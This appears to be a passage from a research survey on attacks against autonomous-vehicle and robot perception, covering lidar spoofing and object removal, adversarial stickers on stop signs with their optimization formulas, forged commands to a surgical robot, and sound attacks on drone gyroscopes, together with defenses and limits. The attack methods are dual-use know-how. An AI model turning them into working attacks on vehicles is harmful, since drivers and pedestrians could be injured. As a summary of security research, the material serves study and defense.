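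| Add a lidar with another wavelength | An attack with a single laser | Higher cost, and the attacker can add a laser too |

Shin and colleagues thought that making small random changes to the pulse timing was the most cost-effective defense. Some manufacturers later built this into their lidars, though for a different reason.

### From false points to a false car

Before driving software brakes for lidar points, it has to recognize an object in them, usually with a trained model. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested whether Baidu's Apollo driving software would recognize spoofed points as an object.

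With better equipment, they could place about 100 false points on a VLP-16, 60 of them reliably. They added these points by computer to lidar data that Baidu had recorded on streets in Sunnyvale, California. They first replayed Shin and colleagues' false points and their own, then tried placing points in 100 directions around the car and in 100 random patterns a few meters ahead of it. Apollo did not report a false obstacle in any of these trials. A real car at close range returns far more points, over a much wider angle, than the attack could produce.

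The researchers then designed the pattern around the model. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and describes the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as their count and maximum height. For each cell the model estimates the probability q that the cell is part of an obstacle, along with a confidence score p for the detection. The attackers looked for the rotation, shift and change of height that would make their points minimize

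Σ (1 − pq)M,

where the sum runs over all cells and M gives the most weight to those near the place where the false obstacle should appear. Minimizing the sum pushes both p and q up in that area.

An ordinary optimization program often got stuck because small adjustments changed the score erratically and large ones hardly changed it. Starting the search from many positions raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time, and Apollo classified the false obstacle as a vehicle in every successful attack.

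So few points were enough partly because of how Apollo prepared its data. Apollo flattened the three-dimensional scene into a grid, which discarded some height information, so the model could group reflections from the road surface with the false points. In one case the attackers added 20 points and Apollo reported an obstacle of 283 points. Cao and colleagues therefore suggested removing ground reflections first, which requires no change to the lidar.

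This experiment combined spoofing with an adversarial example. The laser put false data into the sensor, and the data was shaped to exploit the model. But the attackers had full access to Apollo's model, and they never aimed a laser at a car on the road. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a car go from 43 kilometers per hour to a standstill within a second. Stopping that quickly requires a deceleration of about 12 meters per second squared, twice the rate of hard braking. The simulator did not model the physics of the car, so the result shows only that the false obstacle triggered the software's decision to stop.

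A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) described an attack that did not require access to the model. Detectors have to recognize real cars that return few points because they are far away or partly hidden. An attacker can exploit this by placing a similarly sparse pattern close to the target. The team could reliably produce up to 200 false points.

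### Removing real objects

A false obstacle may make a car brake needlessly, but the car may not brake at all for a pedestrian missing from its data. Shin and colleagues had made a small metal plate disappear by overwhelming the lidar with light. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to remove larger objects by exploiting two ordinary design choices.

By default, many lidars keep only the strongest echo from each direction. Driving software also discards points very close to the sensor. For the VLP-16, the cutoff was 90 centimeters in Apollo and 40 centimeters in Autoware. The attacker sends a strong false echo that appears to come from within the cutoff distance. The lidar keeps the false echo instead of the weaker one from the pedestrian, and the software then discards it, leaving no point in that direction.

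The attacker does not need to know anything about the trained model or draw a precise shape. Cao and colleagues could affect a 45-degree horizontal angle, about 7.7 meters wide at a distance of 10 meters. In an experiment with a vehicle moving at 5 kilometers per hour, they removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a 92.7% success rate. They also built two programs to detect the attack. The better one identified every attack in their data and wrongly flagged only 0.02% of normal data. The other missed 8.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 17.5% of normal data, far too many false alarms for use in traffic.

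### Random timing and coded pulses

Nearly all spoofing research after 2017 used the VLP-16, so it was unclear how far the results applied to other lidars. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, examined nine models, six of them from a newer generation.

With better optics and electronics, the researchers could place more than 6,000 false points on the VLP-16. A car close ahead returns only about 2,000, so they could imitate a car's points directly, without exploiting any weakness in the trained model. They report measurements of false points on seven lidars, but they could choose the shape only on the VLP-16. Another older Velodyne model fired two pulses at once, so its false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. The newer lidars either varied their timing or coded their pulses, to avoid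 interference from other lidars rather than to stop attackers.

Random laser timing ruins the shape of a false object. If the timing varies by 0.3 microseconds, as on the Livox Horizon, a false point can land up to 45 meters from where the attacker wants it. Sato and colleagues applied the errors they had measured to recorded driving data and ran the data through five detectors trained on the same public dataset. The attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, depending on the detector, but random timing lowered the average success rates to between 16% and 34%.

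However, the protection depended heavily on the detector's training data. One design remained vulnerable in every case when trained on the nuScenes dataset, in 90% of cases when trained on data from the ride company Lyft, and in only 16% when trained on data from the robotaxi company Waymo. The most vulnerable versions could recognize a car from as few as ten points, which helps them detect partly hidden cars but also means they can mistake scattered false points for a car.

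A lidar that codes its pulses accepts an echo only if it matches the signal sent. The Hesai XT32 appears to send pulses in pairs and use the gap between them as the code. Random attack pulses occasionally matched the gap, producing up to 113 false points. In the researchers' calculations, about 100 surviving points from a well-drawn fake car were enough to fool most detectors, and the code reduced the attack's success by only 3% on average. The code became an effective defense when ten points survived. A more complex code would help, but it would need more laser light, and lidars must stay safe for eyes.

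Neither method prevented a cruder attack, which Sato and colleagues call high-frequency removal. The attacker fires pulses faster than the lidar does, so at least one false pulse arrives in every listening window. At a million pulses a second, one arrives within a microsecond of the window opening, and the lidar reports a point at a random distance of up to 150 meters, which replaces real objects with noise. The attack requires no knowledge of the lidar's timing, so random timing offers no protection. Outdoors, it made five real cars disappear from a detector's output. Coded pulses did limit the attack, which removed only about 100 points on the XT32.

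### Attacks at road speed

Even in 2023, the fastest target in a published experiment was a vehicle moving at 5 kilometers per hour, and the longest range was about 15 meters. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported tests at 60 kilometers per hour that began from 110 meters away, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*.

The first difficulty was finding the lidar. With an ordinary camera, automatic recognition worked only up to about 5 meters. An infrared camera could find the lidar from more than 100 meters away because it picks up the lidar's own laser as a bright spot. A motor then kept the attack laser pointed at the lidar.

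On a private road, a driver drove a car toward a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while the attack device at the roadside tried to remove the pedestrian from the lidar's data. The lidar was a Livox Horizon, which has random timing. At 60 kilometers per hour, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 meters away, which is roughly the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the same detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 meters. The team made only four runs at each speed, but the difference is large.

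The researchers also developed a way to attack lidars that use coded pulses. Firing more pulses gives the attacker a better chance of matching the code, but it overheats and weakens the attacker's laser. The new device therefore detects when the lidar is scanning the target area, fires rapidly only then, and lets its laser cool for the rest of each rotation. On two lidars with coded pulses, the ordinary high-frequency attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area, while the new version removed at least 96%.

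Tests of this version with a moving car are harder to interpret. At 60 kilometers per hour, the success rate was 100% when the car was more than 40 meters from the pedestrian, but 50% between 20 and 30 meters. The researchers attribute the drop to their device losing track of the lidar's pulses. But at that distance the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack, so the 50% rate is a poor measure of the attack's effect.

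Both versions assumed a straight, flat road because the device could aim only from side to side. The researchers describe the device as costly, unlike the cheap parts used in 2015. They also made a slow-moving vehicle running Autoware hit an inflatable car, which is stronger evidence than a detector's output alone. Before publishing, they notified companies that use lidar in highly automated vehicles. Services such as Waymo may have other defenses, so the tests do not show that a robotaxi on public roads would fail in the same way.

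### Positions, mirrors and radio interference

Vehicles and robots also use lidar to estimate their position by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. False points can disrupt this matching and shift the estimated position, even if no false obstacle appears. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduces a score for how vulnerable the matching is to spoofing and reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot traveling a long distance.

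Attacks that use false lidar points to mislead a vehicle about its position often fail in cities and indoors, where the lidar has many real features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) improved their success in those places by coordinating how the false points change from one scan to the next. The paper also proposes a defense that uses motion sensors inside the vehicle. These sensors measure acceleration and rotation without using light, so checking the lidar against them for sudden disagreements can reveal an attack and limit the error in position. However, the defense relies on the motion sensors, which researchers have attacked on drones.

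An attacker may be able to fool a lidar with mirrors instead of a laser. Petit and colleagues had already noted that reflective surfaces can make a lidar report objects in the wrong place. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks that use flat mirrors to add objects to lidar data or remove them. A mirror redirects the lidar's beam, so the lidar may report a reflected object where there is none and miss what is really there. In simulations with Autoware, this led to dangerous driving decisions. Random timing and coded pulses should offer little protection, because the returning light is the lidar's own and carries the correct code.

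*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports a different kind of attack, which uses electromagnetic interference to disturb the circuits inside the lidar. The interference can affect the light receiver, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam. Optical filters and narrower receiving angles do not block it because the false signal does not enter as light.

### Combining sensors and detecting attacks

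Using a camera alongside lidar can force an attacker to fool both sensors at once, since the camera could still show a pedestrian who is missing from the lidar data. How much this helps depends on how the software resolves disagreements between the sensors. When Cao and colleagues tested their 2023 removal attack on three systems that combine camera and lidar data, the systems' obstacle detection rates still fell by 43% to 76%.

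A second lidar may help less than it seems to because, according to Sato and colleagues, lidars that scan the same area interfere with one another, so each part of the surroundings is likely to be covered by only one. Radar and ultrasonic sensors work on different principles, but Yan, Xu and Liu had shown that they have weaknesses too. Using several types of sensor makes an attack harder but not impossible, and Sato and colleagues consider current combinations far from sufficient.

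A vehicle can also try to recognize that it is under attack. The high-frequency attack leaves a distinctive cloud of random points, which Sato and colleagues think software could detect fairly easily. They suggest that the vehicle should then at least slow down, as drivers do when they can't see well. Slowing down reduces the danger of a collision but lets the attacker disrupt traffic. Shin and colleagues had warned that pulling over on a crowded road might itself be dangerous.

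Detecting an attack also does not restore a pedestrian missing from the lidar data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that earlier defenses cannot prevent such failures, because a point cloud scrambled by the attack contains almost no trace of the real scene. The paper proposes using the full waveform, a record of how the intensity of light at the receiver changes over time. A lidar normally reduces this record to a few distances, which may discard a real echo that arrived with the false ones.

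## Stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign

Unlike the attacks on lidar and cameras, which corrupted a sensor's data, an altered road sign misleads the trained model that interprets the data. In 2017, a group from four American universities put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45". Weeks earlier, researchers at the University of Illinois had argued that this kind of attack posed little threat to autonomous vehicles. The two groups debated the threat into 2018.

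### Computing an adversarial example

An image classifier is in effect a long formula that combines an image's pixel values with a large set of numbers, called weights, to produce a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss J, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to raise the loss.

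The simplest way to do this, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. For an image X with the correct label y, the altered image is

X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y)).

The gradient ∇J shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The method uses only the gradient's sign and changes every value by the same small amount ε. To produce a particular wrong label, an attacker computes the loss with that label in place of the correct one and subtracts the change instead of adding it. Taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each usually works better than one large step.

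The change can be almost invisible because it is spread over many values. Even a 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 of them, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A person would hardly notice a change of 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, but thousands of such changes that all move the loss in the same direction can together produce a different label. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares the result to an optical illusion for machines.

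### From a digital file to a printed page

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio ran the first test with printed adversarial images in 2016. They photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of everyday pictures. Inception misclassified a large share of the photographs.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) points out that Kurakin and his colleagues tested printed images under conditions that were easy for the attacker. The camera faced the page almost head-on, and guide marks on the page let software straighten each photograph and crop it to the original square. Kurakin's team did not test rotation or zoom, and they did not try to make the classifier give the printed images a particular wrong label.

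*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a similar experiment with 113 photographs from a newer phone and changes of between 2 and 16 on the 255-point scale. This time the ordinary attacks stopped working once the images were printed, and the classifier labeled the photographed printouts correctly. When the researchers computed the loss from the classifier's response to the photographed printouts rather than to the digital files, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

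A road sign presents more obstacles than a sheet of paper. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe four:

- The distance and angle of the camera change continuously as a car approaches, and so can the light.
- A change that is too faint for people to see may also be too faint for the camera to record.
- A printer cannot produce every color, and it reproduces others inaccurately.
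- Digital attacks usually alter the whole image, but nobody can alter the trees and sky behind a sign, which also shift as the car moves.

### The dispute over distance and angle

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that movement protects a vehicle. A pattern that works at one distance would fail at others, so a car that took a majority vote over recent camera frames would still recognize the sign.

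The team, from the University of Illinois, photographed stop signs from a car and computed altered versions to fool YOLO, a widely used detector. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few meters away. They allowed themselves unusually strong changes, of up to 51 on the 255-point scale for the single-step method. YOLO detected the following shares of the printed signs:

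| Printed sign | At 0.5 meters | At 1.5 meters |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in a single step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a search that also keeps the change small | 34% | 33% |

The repeated-step attack cut detection by more than half at half a meter but made almost no difference at 1.5 meters. YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 meters, however, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent.

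The patterns that the team computed against a separate sign classifier don't fit the argument. The single-step version lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a meter and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 meters, so it worked better from farther away. Lu and colleagues attributed this to its coarser pattern, which stays visible at a distance. Their data suggest that each pattern works best at a particular distance, which doesn't have to be close to the sign.

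They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it in a Lincoln with a camera on the windshield, while YOLO processed two frames a second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labeled a sign as a sports ball for two frames, which the team thought was probably an ordinary error.

Lu and colleagues designed none of their patterns to work from more than one viewpoint. Their experiment therefore showed that existing methods did poorly on the road, but it did not test what a determined attacker could do. They asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. They also conceded that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, because it disturbed all the detector's outputs instead of targeting its confidence that it had found a stop sign.

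Other specialists objected at once. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Goodfellow said that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Nicolas Papernot, who had worked with Goodfellow on earlier attacks, expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern to work from several angles.

OpenAI published such a pattern within a week. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. A classifier labeled an altered picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2% made "tabby cat" the most probable label again. Athalye then computed another version that kept its false label when the program randomly enlarged, rotated or shifted it.

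The method, called Expectation Over Transformation, replaces a single view with an average over many. For an original image x and a target label y*, it looks for the altered image x′ that maximizes

E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and E is the average over all of them. The first term is high when the classifier gives the target label a high probability under most transformations. The second term penalizes visible differences d between the altered image and the original, weighted by λ. At each step, the program draws a new sample of transformations and adjusts the image to improve the average.

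Athalye and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier chose the target label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labeled it a turtle in only two. The classifier mislabeled a baseball as an espresso, as intended, in 59 photographs. The color printing was quite inaccurate, so the team had included random color errors among the transformations.

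This showed that an adversarial example can survive a change of viewpoint, but not that one pattern could work throughout a car's approach, because the team had tested a much narrower range of distances. The flat pictures varied in size from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original, while a stop sign looks eight times as wide from 5 feet as from 40. Covering a wider range generally requires a more visible change to the image. David Forsyth, one of the Illinois researchers, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

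### Designing stickers for a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested the idea on full-size road signs. They assumed an attacker who has no control over the vehicle but can alter the objects around it. Their program searches for a change δ to the sign that minimizes

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ].

The size term, λ‖M·δ‖, measures how much the stickers change the sign. Raising λ produces a subtler change but makes it harder to fool the classifier.

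M is the mask, a grid with ones where the stickers will go and zeros everywhere else. The program can alter the image only where there are ones, which solves the problem of the background. The researchers found that the mask's position mattered, so they chose it in two stages. They first let the program alter the whole sign, with a size penalty that favors changing a few areas strongly over changing the whole surface slightly. The altered areas showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then placed a mask over those areas and ran the program again.

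The mask also determines the shape of the change. One mask spelled LOVE and HATE above and below the word STOP, like graffiti, and another produced black and white stickers that could pass for abstract art. The stickers are easy to see, but people may ignore them because they are used to vandalized signs. The researchers described this as hiding the change "in the human psyche", though their experiments did not test how drivers react.

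NPS, the non-printability score, penalizes colors that the printer cannot reproduce. The researchers took it from earlier work on printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. For each color p in the design, the score multiplies together the differences between p and every printable color q:

NPS = Σₚ Π_q |p − q|.

If the printer can produce p exactly, one of those differences is zero, so the product is zero and the color adds nothing to the penalty.

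The last term makes the stickers work from different viewpoints by averaging the classifier f's loss J over many images xᵢ of the sign. A low loss means the attack succeeds, because y* is the label the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". The function Tᵢ rotates and resizes the stickers to match the sign in each image.

This resembles Expectation Over Transformation, but Eykholt and colleagues combined simulated variation with real photographs of signs from various distances and angles and in different light, because a simulation may leave out physical effects that matter. Athalye and colleagues considered this a disadvantage because an attacker has to take and prepare many photographs for each object.

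### Results indoors and from a moving car

The researchers built two classifiers. They trained one on the 17 most common types of sign in LISA, an American dataset, and it was 91% accurate on test images. They trained the other on a German dataset in which they had replaced the stop signs with American ones, and it was 95.7% accurate.

For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, ranging from 5 to 40 feet and from head-on to 60 degrees, with the sharpest angles only at close range. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the target label and had correctly labeled an unaltered sign from the same position.

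For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove toward it at up to 20 miles per hour. They cropped the sign out of every tenth frame and gave it to the classifier. Testing every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

| Attack on a stop sign | Classifier | Stationary images with the target label | Drive-by frames with the target label |
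|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | American | 66.67% | No result reported |
| Sticker art | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Sticker art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

With only 15 stationary positions, each photograph changes the result by almost 7 percentage points, so the difference between 80% and 100% is three photographs.

The graffiti-style stickers failed only at distances of 10 feet or less, although they appear less effective than the others. At every position tested from 15 feet outward, the classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45." A car traveling at 20 miles per hour needs about 22 feet to stop, even with hard braking, so it would cross the stop line if it recognized the sign only at 10 feet.

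The drive-by percentages are averages over the car's whole approach to the sign. The researchers expected a vehicle to classify the sign by a vote over several frames, which the misreading would easily win at an error rate of 85%. But Wang and colleagues later found that a car may still stop if it recognizes the sign at the right distance.

The method also worked on other objects. A sticker on a microwave made Inception label it a phone from nine of ten positions. This is useful evidence because Inception is a standard public classifier that the researchers had not built for the experiment. A similar sticker made Inception label a coffee mug a "cash machine" in 10 of 14 photographs, and it misidentified the mug in the other four.

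An attacker could also put a sticker on the camera instead of on the object. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Li, Schmidt and Kolter used a transparent sticker with a few colored dots, which appear in the picture as faint blurs. In tests with a real camera and five pairings of an object with a false label, the classifier chose the false label 52% of the time on average. A sticker on the lens affects every object of the targeted type in view, but the attacker needs physical access to the camera.

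Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their road-sign experiments, including that the attacks were white-box. They thought an attacker might obtain a close copy of a car's model by studying the vehicle, and they left black-box attacks as an open question.

The researchers had also cropped each sign by hand. When they repeated the sticker-art test with partly random crops, the share of images given the target label fell to 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one. The classifiers still mislabeled the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, and failing to recognize a stop sign is dangerous whichever wrong label the classifier gives it.

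No vehicle responded to the signs. A person drove the car, and the phone on it only recorded video. Some press reports missed this. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* stated that the researchers had "tricked self-driving cars" in all of their tests with one altered stop sign, but they had tested a classifier on cropped pictures. The experiment also did not address whether an attacker would bother altering a sign instead of removing it.

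### From classifiers to detectors

The Illinois group argued that a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene, is much harder to fool than a classifier. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other group's pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the pictures. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu, Sibai and colleagues gave no detection rates for the videos and considered the effect too strong to need statistical tests.

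They thought close cropping explained most of the difference. Cropping a sign to its edges and resizing it to a standard square removes most of the variation in distance and angle, so the classifier always receives nearly the same picture. The classifiers also used 32 by 32 pixel images, which may be easier to disrupt. YOLO bases each prediction on an area of at least 64 by 64 pixels and can use the sign's surroundings.

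Detectors also locate objects imprecisely. Researchers measure this by dividing the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover together. A predicted box is commonly accepted if the result is at least 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side would just pass, because the shared area is two-thirds of a box and the total area is four-thirds. A pattern of stickers would have to work despite shifts of this size.

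These are good reasons to expect detectors to be harder to fool, but the test was weak evidence that they are safe. The university group had computed its stickers to fool two particular sign classifiers. Their failure against YOLO and Faster R-CNN showed only that these stickers did not transfer to other models, and stickers designed for a detector might still have worked. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object.

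That changed in December, when both groups reported physical attacks on detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used some of the frames to compute patterns against Faster R-CNN. When they digitally inserted the patterns into new videos, the detector missed nearly every sign. They then printed three patterns to cover a real 30-inch sign and drove past it. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 65% and 43% of frames with the two milder patterns, close to its rates of 58% and 48% for an ordinary sign nearby. With the most extreme pattern, it detected the sign in 37% of frames, against 74% for the ordinary sign. The ordinary sign was 20 inches wide, which made it harder to detect, so the comparison probably understates the patterns' effect.

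Small stickers mostly failed in the Illinois group's tests, even in digital form. Lu and colleagues concluded that a detector's search for boxes acts as a natural defense, because an attacker needs large and obvious changes to overcome it. But slightly blurring an image, which removed the effect of tiny changes to a single picture, did little against large patterns strong enough to work from many viewpoints.

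The university group reported more success with small stickers. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, a short December paper (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), described a video in which YOLO detected the altered sign only when the camera was close to it, probably too late for a car to brake safely.

The full results followed in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLO version 2 divides an image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes. To hide a stop sign, an attack must keep the model from detecting it in any of them. The researchers therefore replaced the loss in their formula with the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and the program tried to lower that maximum below the detection threshold.

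Early versions stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image. To prevent this, the program placed and rotated the sign at random during the search. The researchers also changed the size term to penalize differences between neighboring pixels, because smoother patterns still worked from farther away.

They recorded a few seconds of video of each altered sign, starting 30 feet away, and counted the frames in which the detector did not find a stop sign:

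| Attack | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two rectangular stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The stickers hid the sign from YOLO in most frames, which contradicts the claim that nobody could fool a detector with a physical object. The researchers designed the stickers using white-box access to YOLO and did not use Faster R-CNN, so the Faster R-CNN results indicate how well the attack works against a model it wasn't designed for. Outdoors, Faster R-CNN missed the stickered sign in fewer than one frame in five.

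The Illinois researchers computed their stickers against Faster R-CNN, while the university group computed its own against YOLO, so the two groups' results with small stickers do not directly contradict each other.

Some details of the 2018 test favor the attacker. The percentages include any frames in which the detector would also have missed an ordinary sign, whereas the group's earlier stationary tests excluded such cases. The researchers' version of Faster R-CNN reported an object only when it was at least 80% confident, and it would have detected more of the signs with a lower threshold.

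The distance is a more serious problem. Even with hard braking, a car traveling faster than about 23 miles per hour needs more than 30 feet to stop, so it would have to start braking before the first frame of these videos. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the stickers hide a sign at the distances that matter on faster roads.

The researchers also tried to make YOLO detect stop signs that did not exist. They put several copies of a sticker with a computed pattern on a wall and a cupboard and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary, but false stop signs could make a car brake for no reason.

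Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, a popular account of the work, warned that a real autonomous vehicle would not see the altered sign and might crash at an intersection. Eykholt and colleagues were more cautious in the 2018 paper. They had attacked YOLO in isolation and left open whether the stickers could defeat a complete control system, which would normally base its decisions on a majority of frames. Later researchers studied that question using driving software and commercially available cars.

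## Experiments on surgical robots, drones, factory robots and humanoids

Robots have the same three weak points as cars: the command network, the sensors and the trained model. Four well-known robot experiments between 2012 and 2017 targeted only the first two. Researchers forged commands to a surgical robot, broke into the controller of a factory robot, and brought down drones with sound and with false satellite signals. Fooling a robot's trained model became possible once companies sold robots that take spoken instructions through a language model.

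### Forged commands to a surgical robot

A teleoperated surgical robot copies the hand movements of a surgeon at a console, who may be far away. The Raven II is a two-armed research model that 12 universities had in 2015. It had already worked over the internet in the Mojave Desert, where a drone relayed the last part of the connection by radio. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) considered that radio link the most likely place for an attack, since staff would probably guard the console and the robot. One of the team, Tadayoshi Kohno, had also worked on the Checkoway paper about cars.

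The researchers connected a computer to the network between the console and the robot. They then asked engineering students to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. Twenty students took part, but most individual results come from far fewer.

Some of the attacks required no knowledge of what the messages meant. When the attacking computer randomly discarded 55% of the console's messages, which number about 1,000 a second, the robot still worked but had trouble gripping. At 90%, it was almost unusable. Other attacks delayed the messages. Three students took 33 to 65 seconds to complete the task without a delay and 72 to 745 seconds with delays that mostly stayed well under a second. Bonaci and colleagues reported that the delays made the task five times slower on average, but the times they list give a factor of nearly seven. If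 the students did the tasks in the order listed, the undelayed run came after five delayed ones, so practice may account for some of the difference.

The team also altered the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot, for instance by reversing the grip or inverting the movements of both arms. The five students who rated these attacks all finished the task and adapted to each change within about a second and a half. In an operation, wrong movements lasting that long could injure the patient. Random combinations of changes made students drop blocks or move the arms out of the permitted area.

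The attacker could also take full control of the Raven. The robot used numbered messages and ignored any that arrived out of order, but it did not check who had sent them. A single forged message with a higher number made the surgeon's real messages look out of date, so the robot ignored the surgeon and followed the attacker. On the Prius, by contrast, forged messages had to outnumber the genuine ones.

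The robot's emergency stop allowed an even simpler attack. The Raven halts if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. A single forged message with such a command stopped the robot, and sending it repeatedly kept the operator from restarting it. Valasek and Miller had found something similar on the Jeep, where conflicting messages switched off collision prevention. An emergency stop protects people only if it is safe to stop, which may not be the case in the middle of an operation.

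Bonaci and colleagues proposed the standard methods of encrypting the messages and authenticating their sender. In a test on a separate computer, encryption used about 3 megabytes of extra memory and did not noticeably increase processor load. The staff at the two ends could agree on a secret key by phone. The robot's video might be too much data to encrypt in real time, but the team thought the robot should at least reject any message without proof of its sender.

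This would prevent the takeover but not the delays, because an attacker can delay a message without being able to read it. The researchers therefore also suggested monitoring the connection for signs of interference and limiting how many commands the robot carries out in a given time.

### Inside a factory robot's controller

The Raven experiment placed the attacker between the operator and the robot, while *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) studied attacks on the computer that runs the robot. The paper states that an industrial robot must sense its surroundings precisely, carry out its program correctly, and keep the people around it safe. It shows that an attacker could exploit software vulnerabilities to violate these requirements. The researchers' white paper, *Breaking The Laws Of Robotics* (2017), describes remote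 attacks on a standard robot in their laboratory.

Loss of precision may be the hardest of the three failures to notice, although it sounds the mildest. If the base joint of an arm with a one-meter reach turns 0.1 degrees too far, the tool ends up 1.7 millimeters off target. The arm would appear to work normally while it drilled holes in the wrong place. An attacker who wants to harm a manufacturer may prefer a batch of faulty parts to a robot that visibly goes out of control.

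The attacker does not always need a direct connection to the robot. *Breaking… the laws of robotics*, an account by NECSTLab, the Milan laboratory where several of the team worked, also mentions physical access and infecting a computer that someone later connects to the robot. Checkoway and colleagues' list includes the same kind of attack on cars, using an infected workshop laptop.

Factory robots are harder to fix than the Raven. A follow-up paper, *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, explains that many factory devices were built before network connections were common and treat everything on their network as trustworthy. Factories often cannot replace them promptly. The researchers asked manufacturers and factory operators to plan for attackers when they design and install robots, but this does little for machines already in use. For those, the practical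 option is to restrict what can reach them over the network.

### How sound brings down a drone

A drone with four rotors needs constant correction to stay level. Its flight controller reads a gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation, and adjusts the rotors to cancel unwanted tilt. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) used sound to make the gyroscope report rotation that was not happening.

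The gyroscope in a small drone is a chip containing a tiny mass that constantly vibrates back and forth. When the drone rotates, the mass also moves sideways, because of an effect called the Coriolis force. The size of this force is

F = 2mvΩ,

where m is the mass, v its speed and Ω the rate of rotation. The chip measures the sideways movement electrically and converts it into a rotation rate.

The structure has a resonant frequency, at which small, regular pushes build up into a large movement, as they do on a child's swing. Sound pushes the air in regular waves, and if their frequency matches the chip's, they shake the mass sideways even when the drone is not rotating. The chip cannot distinguish this movement from one caused by rotation, so it outputs a false rotation reading. Flight software reads the chip a few hundred to a few thousand times a second, too slowly to follow a vibration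 of 8,000 cycles a second, so the false readings seem to jump at random.

The flight controller then corrects for the false rotation. For each axis, the open-source software on one of the team's drones computed approximately

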